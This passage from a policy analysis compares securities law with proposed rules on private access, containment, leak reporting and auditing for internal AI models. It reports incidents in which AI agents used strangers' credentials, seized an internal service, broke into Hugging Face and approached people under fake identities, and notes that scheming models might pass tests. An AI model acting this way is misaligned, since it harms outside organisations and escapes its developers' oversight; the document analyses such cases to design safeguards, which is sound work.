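Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the people its products affect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. In the new statement, Anthropic would have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. For internal models, those answers would be more useful than adding to the warnings to shareholders, which already run to 69,800 words.

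## Attaching conditions to private access

A law that lets developers keep some models private also has to stop those models from spreading through the people who have access to them. The same problem arises in securities law whenever a private buyer wants to sell, so the law attaches conditions to both the first sale and later resales. Most of these conditions have a plausible counterpart for AI models, but all of them depend on a security staying with its holder until someone decides to transfer it.

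### Buyers who mean to resell

The private placement exemption would not keep shares from the public if a company could sell them to one bank and let the bank resell them to everyone else. The Securities Act prevents this by treating the bank as an underwriter. The definition in the SEC's *Revisions to Rules 144 and 145* (2007) also covers anyone who takes part in the distribution, even indirectly, and anyone who buys shares in order to distribute them from a person who controls the issuer. An underwriter can't use the separate exemption for ordinary resales. The company may lose its own exemption too, because its sale to the bank was the first step in a public offering.

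It is hard to prove what a buyer intended because the Act gives no criteria. People used to look at how long she had held the shares and whether her circumstances had changed unforeseeably. According to the preliminary note to Rule 144 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), relying on these factors alone led to uncertainty.

At the first sale, Rule 502(d) now requires the company to take reasonable care that its buyers are not underwriters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a company meets this standard if it takes three steps. It asks each buyer whether she is buying for herself or for others. Before the sale, it tells her in writing that the shares are unregistered and that she can't resell them without registration or an exemption. It then puts a legend to that effect on the certificate. A company that takes other precautions can still argue that they were enough.

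As with the robotics start-up's shares, the transfer agent removes the legend only with the company's consent. If the company refuses, the SEC will not intervene, and the investor has to rely on state law.

### When shares can reach the public

Under Rule 144, whether shares can be resold depends on facts the seller can check instead of on her intentions. An ordinary investor in a company that files regular reports with the SEC must hold her shares for six months. She can then sell as many as she likes, provided the company's reports are up to date, and that condition lapses once she has held the shares for a year. If the company files no reports, she must wait the full year but can then sell freely (Mayer Brown, *Recap of Rule 144*, 2020).

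Directors, executives and large shareholders who control the company face further conditions, which keep their sales similar to routine trading. They can't solicit buyers, they must notify the SEC of all but small sales, and they can sell only a limited amount in any three-month period. These conditions apply even to shares they bought on the stock exchange.

Suppose a listed company has 10 million shares outstanding, and 140,000 of them change hands in an average week. A director wants to sell 400,000 shares that she has held for two years. In any three months she may sell 1% of the outstanding shares (100,000) or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks (140,000), whichever is greater, so her cap is 140,000. If trading stays at that level, she needs three instalments over at least six months. If her husband, who lives with her, sells 40,000 shares of his own, she can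 sell only 100,000 in the same three months.

The cap was once much tighter. The Lipton Archive's *Revised Rule 144* (1974) describes a six-month limit equal to the lesser of the two amounts. Under that rule, the director could have sold about 17,000 shares a month, compared with about 47,000 today.

The SEC has also shortened the holding period. Investors had to wait two years to resell when the rule began in 1972, one year from 1997, and six months from February 2008 if the company files reports. The SEC said in 2007 that the wait is meant to show that the seller did not buy in order to distribute, and that six months at risk of loss was a reasonable sign of this. A longer wait makes private shares harder to sell, so investors pay less for them and raising money costs companies more. Most commenters agreed with the change, though an association of state securities regulators opposed it.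 As of September 2026, SEC staff were considering amendments that would make the safe harbour available more often, according to Haughey's *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026).

Rule 144A, which the SEC (1990) adopted to help large institutions trade with each other, lets holders resell restricted shares without a holding period to "qualified institutional buyers", generally institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities. The shares stay restricted, so they can circulate among these institutions without entering the public market. According to an article on Mondaq, the rule excludes shares of the same class as those already listed on a stock exchange. Since 2015, a separate exemption has covered some private resales to accredited investors, according to PLI's *Securities Law and Practice Deskbook*.

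Regulation S covers sales outside the United States. A company can use it while running a private placement at home, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the foreign buyers don't count towards the limits on the domestic sale. The danger is that those buyers will promptly resell to Americans, which is known as flowback. Shares that a US company sells abroad this way are therefore restricted, and for six months or a year the buyers generally can't sell them to Americans without registration or another exemption.

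### Who gets access to a model, and what they promise

An organisation that seeks private access to a model to pass it on to others is the closest AI equivalent of an underwriter. Suppose a developer gives a new model to one phone maker, which builds it into an assistant for 20 million customers. A sensible rule would treat the phone maker as a conduit and the release as public, even though the developer could describe it as a limited release to a single organisation. The same rule could cover a company that wants access so it can train a cheaper copy on the model's outputs and sell that copy.

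Following Rule 502(d), the developer would ask each recipient what it wants the model for and who will use it. The recipient would promise in writing to limit the model to that purpose and those users, to bind its contractors to the same terms, and not to train other models on the outputs without permission. It would also promise to report any suspected leak.

Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access inside the company, based on what each person's work requires and, potentially, on security clearance. They note that rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides also limit use inside an organisation. They add that other AI systems, as well as people, may have privileged access to an internal model. An agent that can call a stronger model gains the use of its capabilities, so the access list should include agents and name an employee responsible for each one.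 Securities law's treatment of insiders suggests that employees who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards could face stricter terms than their colleagues, even for a model already on sale.

In a limited release, the developer should approve and record each new user. A law modelled on Rule 144A might instead let partners share access among themselves if they have met the developer's security requirements, as organisations that joined Project Glasswing in its June expansion had to do for Anthropic. But an organisation that shares a model still has it, unlike an investor who sells a share, so each exchange would add another place from which the model could leak. The developer also couldn't close an account it didn't know about. Partners could still share what they discover with the model.

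Regulation S, which exempts securities sold outside the United States from registration, fits AI models badly. A foreign partner with a copy of the weights could immediately sell access over the internet to customers in the developer's own country. Leaving foreign users out of the count of people with private access would also make little sense, because an agent running abroad can break into a domestic company as easily as one running domestically. The conditions on private access would therefore have to apply wherever the model runs.

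### A record for weights and derived models

A legend on a security works because a transfer agent checks it before a sale. A label attached to a file of model weights has no effect unless someone checks it, and a thief could delete it. It would mainly help honest organisations, and cloud hosts that agreed to run restricted weights only for customers named in the record. Those hosts would refuse other customers, much as a transfer agent refuses an improper transfer. An organisation that runs the weights on its own computers would face no such check, which is a good reason to keep the weights with the developer and give others access through accounts.

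The record should identify the model, everyone who has received it and the terms they accepted. It should also list the tests the developer has run on this version and any safeguards it has removed.

Conditions are harder to attach to models derived from a restricted one. In securities law, a private buyer normally takes on the seller's restrictions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proposed SEC Rule 144 Amendments* explains that restricted status depends on how someone acquired a security, not on their relationship with the company. By analogy, a model fine-tuned or distilled from a restricted model should start out restricted, whoever makes it. A record of what each model was derived from would also help in an emergency. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped using related models but overlooked one checkpoint for several days.

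Restrictions that pass from a model to those trained on its outputs need a limit. Internal agents already produce training data, so a rule that covered every model trained on any restricted output could soon restrict most of a developer's products. A developer could have the restrictions on a derived model lifted by testing it and showing that it lacks the abilities and flaws that justified restricting the original model.

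| Form of access | Who may have it | Main promises | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff account | Employees whose work requires it, and approved agents | Approved tasks only; no shared accounts | Users, agents and their purposes |
| Outside account | Organisations that pass the developer's checks | As for staff; no resale; no training on outputs without permission | Named users, including contractors |
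| Copy of the weights | Organisations that can also secure and contain the model | As for outside accounts; delete copies on request | Location of every copy |
| Derived model | The same people as its parent, until tests justify more | The parent's terms | Parent model, changes and new tests |

### What to publish before access widens

Rule 144's information condition requires that facts about a company's business, officers and finances be public even if the company files no reports. A developer could publish a similar short document before the first outside organisation gets access, and update it before each major expansion. It would describe what the model can do, who tested it, which safeguards apply to the new users and whether the model has leaked before. Details that would help an attacker could go only to the regulator.

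Disclosures about models used only internally should go to a smaller audience. Stix and colleagues propose that, before deploying a model internally, developers prepare a "system card" describing its abilities and safety measures and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The public document could then build on the same card, which would make it harder for a developer to put off looking for a model's dangers until it wants to sell it.

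Under Rule 144, an ordinary investor who has held shares for a year in a company that files no reports can sell them even if the company has published nothing. This is a poor precedent for AI models because bystanders can't opt out of a model's risks. Time alone should never excuse a developer from publishing.

### Does a waiting period make sense for a model?

An investor who has risked her money for six months probably didn't buy shares in order to resell them at once. In 2007 the SEC proposed to pause Rule 144's holding period while an investor hedged, or protected herself against a fall in the share price. Some commenters objected that this could make it harder to raise capital, and the rule has no such provision today.

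Keeping a model on a server for six months provides no comparable evidence, because its abilities and flaws stay the same. A fixed waiting period could even make things worse by prolonging purely internal use.

A delay is useful if someone has work to do during it, as with Anthropic's 24-hour stress test of Claude Mythos Preview or the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. A regulator might need several weeks to read a developer's safety information and raise objections. The law should name the task and, where possible, allow wider access once it is complete. The work of fixing software flaws is never quite finished, so a delay for that purpose would need an end date.

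The SEC's two holding periods offer some guidance on how long a review should last. Investors must wait longer to resell shares when a company files no reports, because the public knows less about it. Similarly, a developer that has published current safety information could get a shorter review than one that has published little. Buying more shares doesn't restart the holding period for shares an investor already owns, but a review should restart after any important change to the model, such as giving it new tools, because the earlier tests didn't cover the changed model.

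The volume limit on insiders may be a better precedent than the holding period. If access can grow only gradually, problems can appear while fewer people are using the model. Under a rule that let the number of organisations double every three months, Anthropic could have expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 to about 100 in June 2026, rather than to about 200. However, the other 100 or so would have waited longer for a tool meant to protect them. The number of organisations is also only a crude measure of danger.

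### Containing a model that can act

A share certificate does nothing until someone decides to sell it. Even when a borrower defaults and a bank takes the shares she pledged, someone at the bank has to decide to sell them. But an AI agent can reach outsiders even if everyone with access keeps their promises about sharing it.

Several incidents in 2026 show that conditions on access do not always prevent harm. Nobody at OpenAI passed the research prototype to an outsider, so even the strictest promise not to share it would have made no difference to Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute was an authorised user with a legitimate purpose, yet its agents approached real people under fake identities. In Anthropic's tests, a contract requiring Irregular to keep the environment offline might have settled who was liable, but it would not have disconnected a system that was online by mistake.

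A rule against passing on the model would not have covered the people who decided to run hacking tests with reduced safeguards, or whoever at OpenAI decided to resume them on 7 July, because none of them meant to give outsiders anything. People still arguably made the important choices, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for what their models do.

Rule 502(d)'s inquiry into a buyer's plans doesn't solve the problem either. A company can hold a buyer to her answer, but a model's answer isn't binding. Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's) before using them internally. Such tests provide some evidence, though a model that is good at scheming may also be able to pass them.

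The law therefore needs a separate duty of containment. Anyone running a model that could harm outsiders should first find out what it can reach and have someone outside the team test the barriers. They should watch the model while it runs and be able to stop it quickly. If it gets past a barrier, they should stop the work until they understand how. In July, OpenAI instead resumed its tests two days after opening a security incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one.

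A developer should not be able to hand this duty to a contractor. A check before the first run could have shown Anthropic that Irregular's environment was online. If a partner holds the weights, both organisations should have the duty, because the partner controls the computers and the developer knows most about how the model behaves.

It is harder to decide how strict the duty should be. A fixed checklist like the one in Rule 502(d) would give developers certainty, but it would soon become outdated as models advanced, and OpenAI could have satisfied an item on limiting internet access. Automatic liability for every escape might discourage developers from running the tests that reveal what a model can do. A general duty of reasonable care seems better, with the amount of care depending on the model's abilities and on what its developer already knows. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that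 standard in July, given the warning signs its staff had seen. A developer whose model escaped for the first time, after independent testers had found no way out, would have a much stronger defence.

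## Deciding what a leak sets off and how fast

A model may leak even when its developer has taken reasonable care, so the law also has to specify what happens next. Financial regulators face this problem when confidential news about a company leaks. Some of their rules give the company about a day to publish the news, while others let the company wait for as long as it can keep the news secret.

### When confidential news gets out

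Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") is the SEC's rule against telling some investors important news before others. It applies when a company that reports to the SEC gives such news to people likely to trade on it, such as stock analysts or shareholders. Under the eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the company must publish the news at the same moment if it shared it on purpose, or "promptly" if it did so by accident.

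The eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions* sets the limit for "promptly" at 24 hours after a senior official learns of the accidental disclosure, or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. Suppose a finance director reveals a poor sales forecast to an analyst on a Friday and realises her mistake at 8 p.m. The 24 hours run out on Saturday evening, but the exchange doesn't open until Monday morning, so the company has until then. It can disclose the forecast by filing a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, or by another method that reaches the public broadly.

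The clock starts only when a senior official, such as a director or executive, learns of the disclosure, so an engineer's knowledge is not enough. The rule also covers an official who knows of the disclosure but is "reckless in not knowing" that the news was important and secret. But an employee who passes on news in breach of a duty of trust does not count as acting for the company, so a rogue leak does not trigger the rule. An AI agent that defies its instructions resembles that employee, so an AI law that copied this wording could exempt the most worrying leaks.

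Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to disclose as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA consults on MAR guidelines* (2026) lists the original conditions for delaying disclosure: the company needed a legitimate interest in waiting, could not mislead the public, and had to keep the information confidential.

The EU loosened these rules from 5 June 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* explains that a company in merger talks, for example, no longer has to disclose each step of the negotiations while they remain confidential. The United Kingdom still has the older rules. The EU also replaced the condition about misleading the public with a more specific test of whether the information contrasts with the company's latest public statement on the same matter, according to the European Commission's *Commission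 Delegated Regulation* (2026). A company that can no longer ensure confidentiality has to disclose the information, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms* (2026).

The comparison with public statements would work well for AI. A developer that had told the public its hacking tests ran in a sealed environment could not keep quiet after learning that they didn't. But an AI law should replace the confidentiality condition with a requirement that the developer has contained the model, rather than that it has kept the incident secret. Google kept its three break-ins out of the news for about seven weeks, and during that time it could have argued that confidentiality still held.

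### Cyberattacks on a company's own systems

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023, looks closer to the problem because it deals with hacking. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. One example of unreasonable delay, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, is extending internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity.

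The definition of an incident fits AI poorly. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defined an incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through OpenAI's systems, but the systems they endangered there were Hugging Face's. Their separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure fits the definition much better. Had the rule applied, OpenAI might have had to report the attack on its own infrastructure but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

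A lawyer could try to stretch the definition, which covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and if it kept data there, part of the platform might count. But the duty to report would then depend on whether the victim happened to be one of the developer's suppliers.

Harm to others can still make an incident material once it meets the definition. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), who then ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, tells companies to consider their reputation, customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. A developer whose model broke into a hospital's computers would worry about all of these, but the test is still how much the incident matters to the developer's investors.

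The procedure is more useful than the definition. A company can't wait until it understands an incident's full impact. It files what it knows and adds missing facts within four business days of establishing them. An instruction included in the law firm Debevoise's comparison of the proposed and final rules (2023) lets the company leave out technical details that would hinder its response or repairs.

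### Undoing an illegal sale

Securities law has a stronger remedy when a company sells unregistered shares without a valid exemption. Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act gives the buyer a right to rescission, which means she can return the shares and recover her money with interest, minus any income she received from them. If she paid $10,000, is owed $500 in interest and has received $300 in dividends, she gets $10,200. If she has already sold the shares, she can claim damages instead. She doesn't have to prove that the company deceived her or was careless, but she generally has only a year from the violation to sue.

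A company can lose its exemption for the whole offering because of one improper sale, which gives every buyer a right to a refund, so a small mistake could ruin it. Under Rule 508, the company can still rely on the exemption against a particular buyer if it shows that the condition it broke was not directly intended to protect that buyer, that the breach was insignificant to the offering as a whole, and that it made a reasonable attempt in good faith to comply.

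Suppose a company forgets to send the required documents to one of its 20 unaccredited buyers. That buyer can demand her money back, but the other 19 probably can't. Some breaches always count as significant, including advertising an offering that must stay private and exceeding the limit of 35 unaccredited buyers. The SEC can still act on a breach that Rule 508 excuses.

### Which event should count

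An AI law could impose a duty when a model contacts outsiders, gains unauthorised access, or causes harm. "Contact" has to mean contact the developer did not allow, because many agents use the internet for their ordinary work.

| Event | Contact the developer did not allow | Unauthorised access | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts test results on GitHub | Yes | No | None known |
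| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face credentials in May | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Agent in the UK institute's tests presses a software maintainer under fake identities | Yes | No | None known |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief copies an internal model's weights (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not for months |

OpenAI's technical report describes the May events. On 13 May an agent with permission to use the internet tried to find a file on Hugging Face with an access token that its owner had accidentally exposed. On 26 May other agents used six exposed tokens and created a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in. Neither episode seems to have harmed anyone, but both showed that the company's agents would use strangers' credentials to finish a task.

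A duty that applies only after harm occurs would miss these episodes. Like the current state laws, it would also take effect too late when weights are stolen. Unauthorised access is a better trigger, but it leaves out agents that deceive people without breaking into anything. Forbidden contact would cover every case in the table, but also many that don't need to be reported.

The law could attach duties to more than one of these events. It could require the developer to record and investigate forbidden contact, and to notify others of unauthorised access, deception of an outsider or the loss of a copy of the weights. The amount of harm would affect what happens next, but the developer would have to report a serious leak even if nobody had been hurt yet.

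For products that an internal model helped to build, a duty could begin when the developer has reason to believe that the product has inherited a dangerous ability or flaw.

### When the clock should start

Existing deadlines range from one to 15 days. Gluck compares the relevant section of California's SB 53 (available on Counsel Stack, a legal database) with New York's RAISE Act. The EU's Code of Practice varies its deadlines by type of harm.

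| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Both state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
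| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Regulation FD | 24 hours or the next trading day | A senior official learns of the disclosure | The public |
| Item 1.05 | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material | The public |

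OpenAI's experience suggests that the choice of starting point can matter far more than the fivefold difference between New York's deadline and California's longer one. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, a delay of 56 days, 10 days or one day, depending on the starting point. The next table shows when disclosure would have been due under different combinations of starting point and deadline. It assumes that each starting event would have triggered the duty and that a public statement would have satisfied it.

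| Starting point | Days until 21 July | Due after 24 hours | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: around this date, staff see forbidden internet access | 56 | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert | 24 | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | 16 | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
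| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 10 | 12 July | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 1 | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines ran from 26 May, OpenAI would have missed even the 15-day one by 41 days, but if they ran from 20 July, it would have met all four. Choosing the later start date moves the due date by 55 days, whereas extending the deadline from 24 hours to 15 days moves it by only 14.

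The starting point also determines whether a report could have prevented anything. Every deadline that runs from 26 May ends before the break-in, as do the three shorter deadlines if they run from 27 June or 5 July. Even a one-hour deadline could not have helped if it ran from 20 July.

The case that a prompt report would have helped is stronger for 5 July than for the earlier dates. In May, the staff who saw the forbidden internet access could not have known where it would lead, and a regulator might have filed their report and done nothing. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. A regulator told promptly would have had a good reason to ask why the tests were resuming on 7 July.

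A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic learned of its break-ins because it chose to search its records. If such break-ins were reportable under a discovery rule like California's, a developer that never searched would never have a deadline to meet. Item 1.05 gives companies another way to delay, because the four days begin only once the company decides that an incident is material.

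New York's "reasonable belief" wording is better because the clock can start before the developer reaches a formal conclusion. But someone still has to learn the facts before it starts, and the law has to specify whose knowledge counts. Under a rule like Regulation FD, which depends on what senior officials know, what OpenAI's staff saw in May would not have counted. The warning signs of early July might not have counted either, because the leaders who handled them missed their significance.

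An AI law could therefore treat a developer as knowing whatever any employee or contractor knows and whatever its monitoring systems flag. Counting alerts as knowledge would, on its own, give developers a reason to install fewer monitoring systems, so the law would also have to require monitoring. The deadline should also start when a victim, an evaluator or a cloud host tells the developer about a leak.

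A second deadline could run from the leak itself. A developer would have to report within 60 days of a break-in, whether or not it had noticed, unless it could show that it had monitored its models and searched its logs properly. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, so the company would have missed this deadline by the time it began searching in late July, and would have needed to show that its earlier monitoring was good enough. Without such a deadline, developers that never search would do better than those that do, although the rule seems harsh on a company that eventually searched.

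News of an unexplained attack could also trigger a duty for developers to search their logs. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, for example, could have prompted a search by every developer running hacking tests. Anthropic found its cases within a day of starting to look, although other companies' records may be harder to search.

### Who should hear first

Regulation FD is meant to get information to all investors at the same time so that nobody can trade on a secret. After a model leak, the people in danger should hear first, because they may need to change passwords or disconnect servers. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to tell the company its model broke into.

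Victims may also draw the wrong conclusions if nobody tells them who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. Bailey writes that many of the experts he spoke to had assumed the attacker was a foreign government probing American defences. If officials made the same assumption after an attack on a power grid, they might act against the wrong country.

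The developer should therefore contact affected organisations as soon as it can identify them, and tell them which accounts and systems the model reached. It should notify the maker of any flawed software at about the same time. OpenAI showed that this is possible when it reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July, the day after it found that its agents had taken over an internal service. Hugging Face instead needed to be warned that agents able to find such flaws had been getting onto the internet, though OpenAI could not yet have known that Hugging Face in particular was at risk.

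A regulator can help by comparing reports. California lets members of the public report safety incidents, so a victim can file one even if it doesn't know whose model attacked it. If a regulator had received OpenAI's report by 10 July and Hugging Face's on 16 July, it might have connected the two several days before the companies did on 20 July.

For a leak report to help victims and other developers, the regulator must be able to warn them. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not list victims or other developers as recipients. Several developers had used test environments from Irregular, so an early anonymous warning about one environment might have helped them all.

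The developer can usually wait to tell the public until affected organisations have had a few days to protect themselves. If it can't identify or reach them, it should publish sooner, because a public notice may be the only warning they get. Anthropic had still not reached one of its three victims when it announced its break-ins on 30 July.

### What the developer should have to do

After a leak, a developer might have to give notice, submit to an outside review, stop using the model, or meet all the public obligations that apply to a released model. Some of these requirements are much more burdensome than others, so the law should match them to the kind of leak.

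Stopping work is most useful early, while the developer still controls the model. The duty of containment would already require the developer to stop when a model gets past a barrier, but someone outside the team should decide when work can safely continue. Before OpenAI resumed its tests in July, it blocked the routes its agents had used and removed a shared credential from new work. But within a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet through the same software in another way. An outside reviewer might have asked whether a model that had found one unknown flaw would find another.

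The halt should cover the test or task involved and, if the cause lies in the model itself, other work with the same access. Stopping every use of the model after every minor breach would disrupt safety research too. A law could set an initial halt of perhaps five days and require the reviewer to give reasons for extending it.

Full public obligations make the most sense when the developer no longer controls who can use the model. If someone steals the weights, the thief can use the model and share it with anyone, so defenders need to know what it can do. The developer should publish the safety information that a release would have required, except for details that would mainly help attackers. If an agent has broken into another company but the developer has shut it down and still controls every copy, outsiders have no more access to the model than before, so a public account of the incident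 would be more useful than a full set of release documents.

Rule 508 offers a sensible way to treat small breaches. A model could keep its internal status if the broken condition did not protect outsiders, the breach was minor and the developer had tried in good faith to comply. The model that posted test results on GitHub would probably qualify, provided the results were harmless. OpenAI's hacking tests would not, because the limits on internet access existed partly to protect organisations like Hugging Face. The law could also list breaches that are always significant, such as losing a copy of the weights. As under Rule 508, the regulator should still be able to penalise a breach that doesn't change the model's status.

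### The costs of reporting early

Early reporting could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents made forbidden contact with an outsider once every thousand days, the company would have about 30 cases a day, or 11,000 a year.

Item 1.05 has produced few reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), 41 companies had disclosed new incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 15 under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. These numbers are low partly because companies have to report only material incidents, so they are a poor guide to how many reports a broader AI rule would produce. The two categories are still worth copying. Gerding encouraged companies to keep incidents they had not judged material out of Item 1.05, so that investors could recognise the serious ones.

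An AI developer could likewise report minor contacts in a monthly summary and send individual notices only for serious leaks. It could also report related events together. Item 1.05 already covers "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", but SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade groups, objects that nobody knows whether this means attacks by the same person, of the same kind or within a certain period. An AI law could define related events as those that involve the same model and the same test. The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions would then have needed two reports, one for each model.

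The trade groups want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) argues that companies may have to disclose an attack while it is still under way, which distracts the people fighting it and can alert the attacker. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety, but the groups consider this exception too narrow and too complicated to work.

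The danger is at least as great for AI, since a report might describe a software flaw that thousands of companies have not fixed. But this is mainly a reason to delay publication. The trade groups themselves argue that companies should share details of their security practices confidentially with regulators instead of publishing them. A developer's first notice could go to the regulator and the victims, and state only what happened, who is affected and whether the model is under control. The developer could publish the technical details once a fix exists, or by a set deadline if the fix is slow. Leaving those details out of the first notice would also make the regulator's files less attractive to thieves.

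Developers may also fear that candour will hurt them, since early reports often contain mistakes. OpenAI's did when it described the main model behind the intrusion as a pre-release model. Gharia notes that companies can face lawsuits over incomplete statements under Item 1.05, and that the trade groups want a safe harbour for forward-looking statements if the SEC keeps Item 1.05. Regulation FD is more lenient in one respect, because failing to publish does not by itself count as fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though the SEC can still punish it.

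An AI law could protect developers who make honest mistakes in an early report if they correct them promptly. California allows developers to amend their reports, but requiring amendments, as Item 1.05 does, would be better. The law could also reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a leak before anyone else identifies it. Anthropic would have had a good claim to this reduction for the break-ins it found in its own logs. A developer that waits for a newspaper to expose the leak should get no reduction. The protection should not cover deliberate lies or excuse carelessness that caused the leak, and victims should still be able to sue.

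The hardest objection to answer is that a leak can't be undone the way an illegal share sale can. In rescission, the buyer returns her shares and the company returns her money. Hugging Face had bought nothing when a model attacked it, so it had nothing to return. Even without proof of carelessness, the law could require the developer to pay for rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, just as a buyer of illegally sold shares doesn't have to prove fraud. Limiting automatic payment to these clean-up costs would be less likely to discourage safety testing than imposing liability for every consequence of an escape. But no payment can recover copied data or stolen weights, so the duties to investigate and to halt have to begin when a barrier fails, while the developer can still stop the model.

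## Checking what developers say about internal use

A developer that must report leaks, count its agents or contain its models usually holds the only evidence that it has done so. Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, because the managers who prepare them know far more than investors do. Securities law therefore requires companies to hire outside accountants, and it requires more of those accountants as a company raises money from more of the public.

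### More checks as the public's exposure grows

A company that sells shares privately to accredited investors doesn't legally need an accountant to check its figures. The investors can ask for audited accounts and refuse to buy without them. Members of the public who put small sums into a company don't have that bargaining power, so the law sets a minimum level of checking for them.

| How the company raises money | Who must check its accounts |
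|---|---|
| Private placement with accredited investors only | Nobody |
| Private placement that includes unaccredited buyers | Normally an auditor, if the offering exceeds $20 million |
| Crowdfunding, up to $124,000 | The company's chief executive certifies them |
| Crowdfunding, $124,000 to $618,000 | An independent accountant reviews them |
| Crowdfunding, above $618,000 | An auditor, though a review is enough for a first offering of up to $1.235 million |
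| Stock exchange listing | An auditor, every year |
| Stock exchange listing, larger companies | An auditor, who also tests internal controls |

The crowdfunding limits date from 2022. In a review, the accountant questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense. An auditor also compares the company's records with outside evidence, for example by asking a bank to confirm the company's cash balance. Internal controls are the procedures that prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that nobody can both approve a payment and send it. Testing them is expensive, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most listed companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

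A law on internal models could use a similar scale. An executive's signed statement might be enough for an isolated coding agent, while a model that can hack would need a full audit. Size measures could determine which developers the law covers. But the lowest level of the securities scale requires no check, which works only because private investors can protect themselves by negotiating. Bystanders can't negotiate with a developer, so some outside check should apply whenever a model could affect them.

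The test of internal controls is probably the most useful part to copy. Whether the controls work beforehand matters more for a developer, because it can't recall stolen weights the way a company can correct its accounts after an auditor finds a mistake.

### Who pays the auditor, and who inspects the auditor

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. An auditor that objected to a client's accounts risked losing both kinds of work. At the time, accounting firms largely policed themselves by reviewing each other's work.

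Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies under SEC supervision. Public companies and brokerages fund it through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding money. The Act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

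PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and count those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four firms, this deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the rate then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

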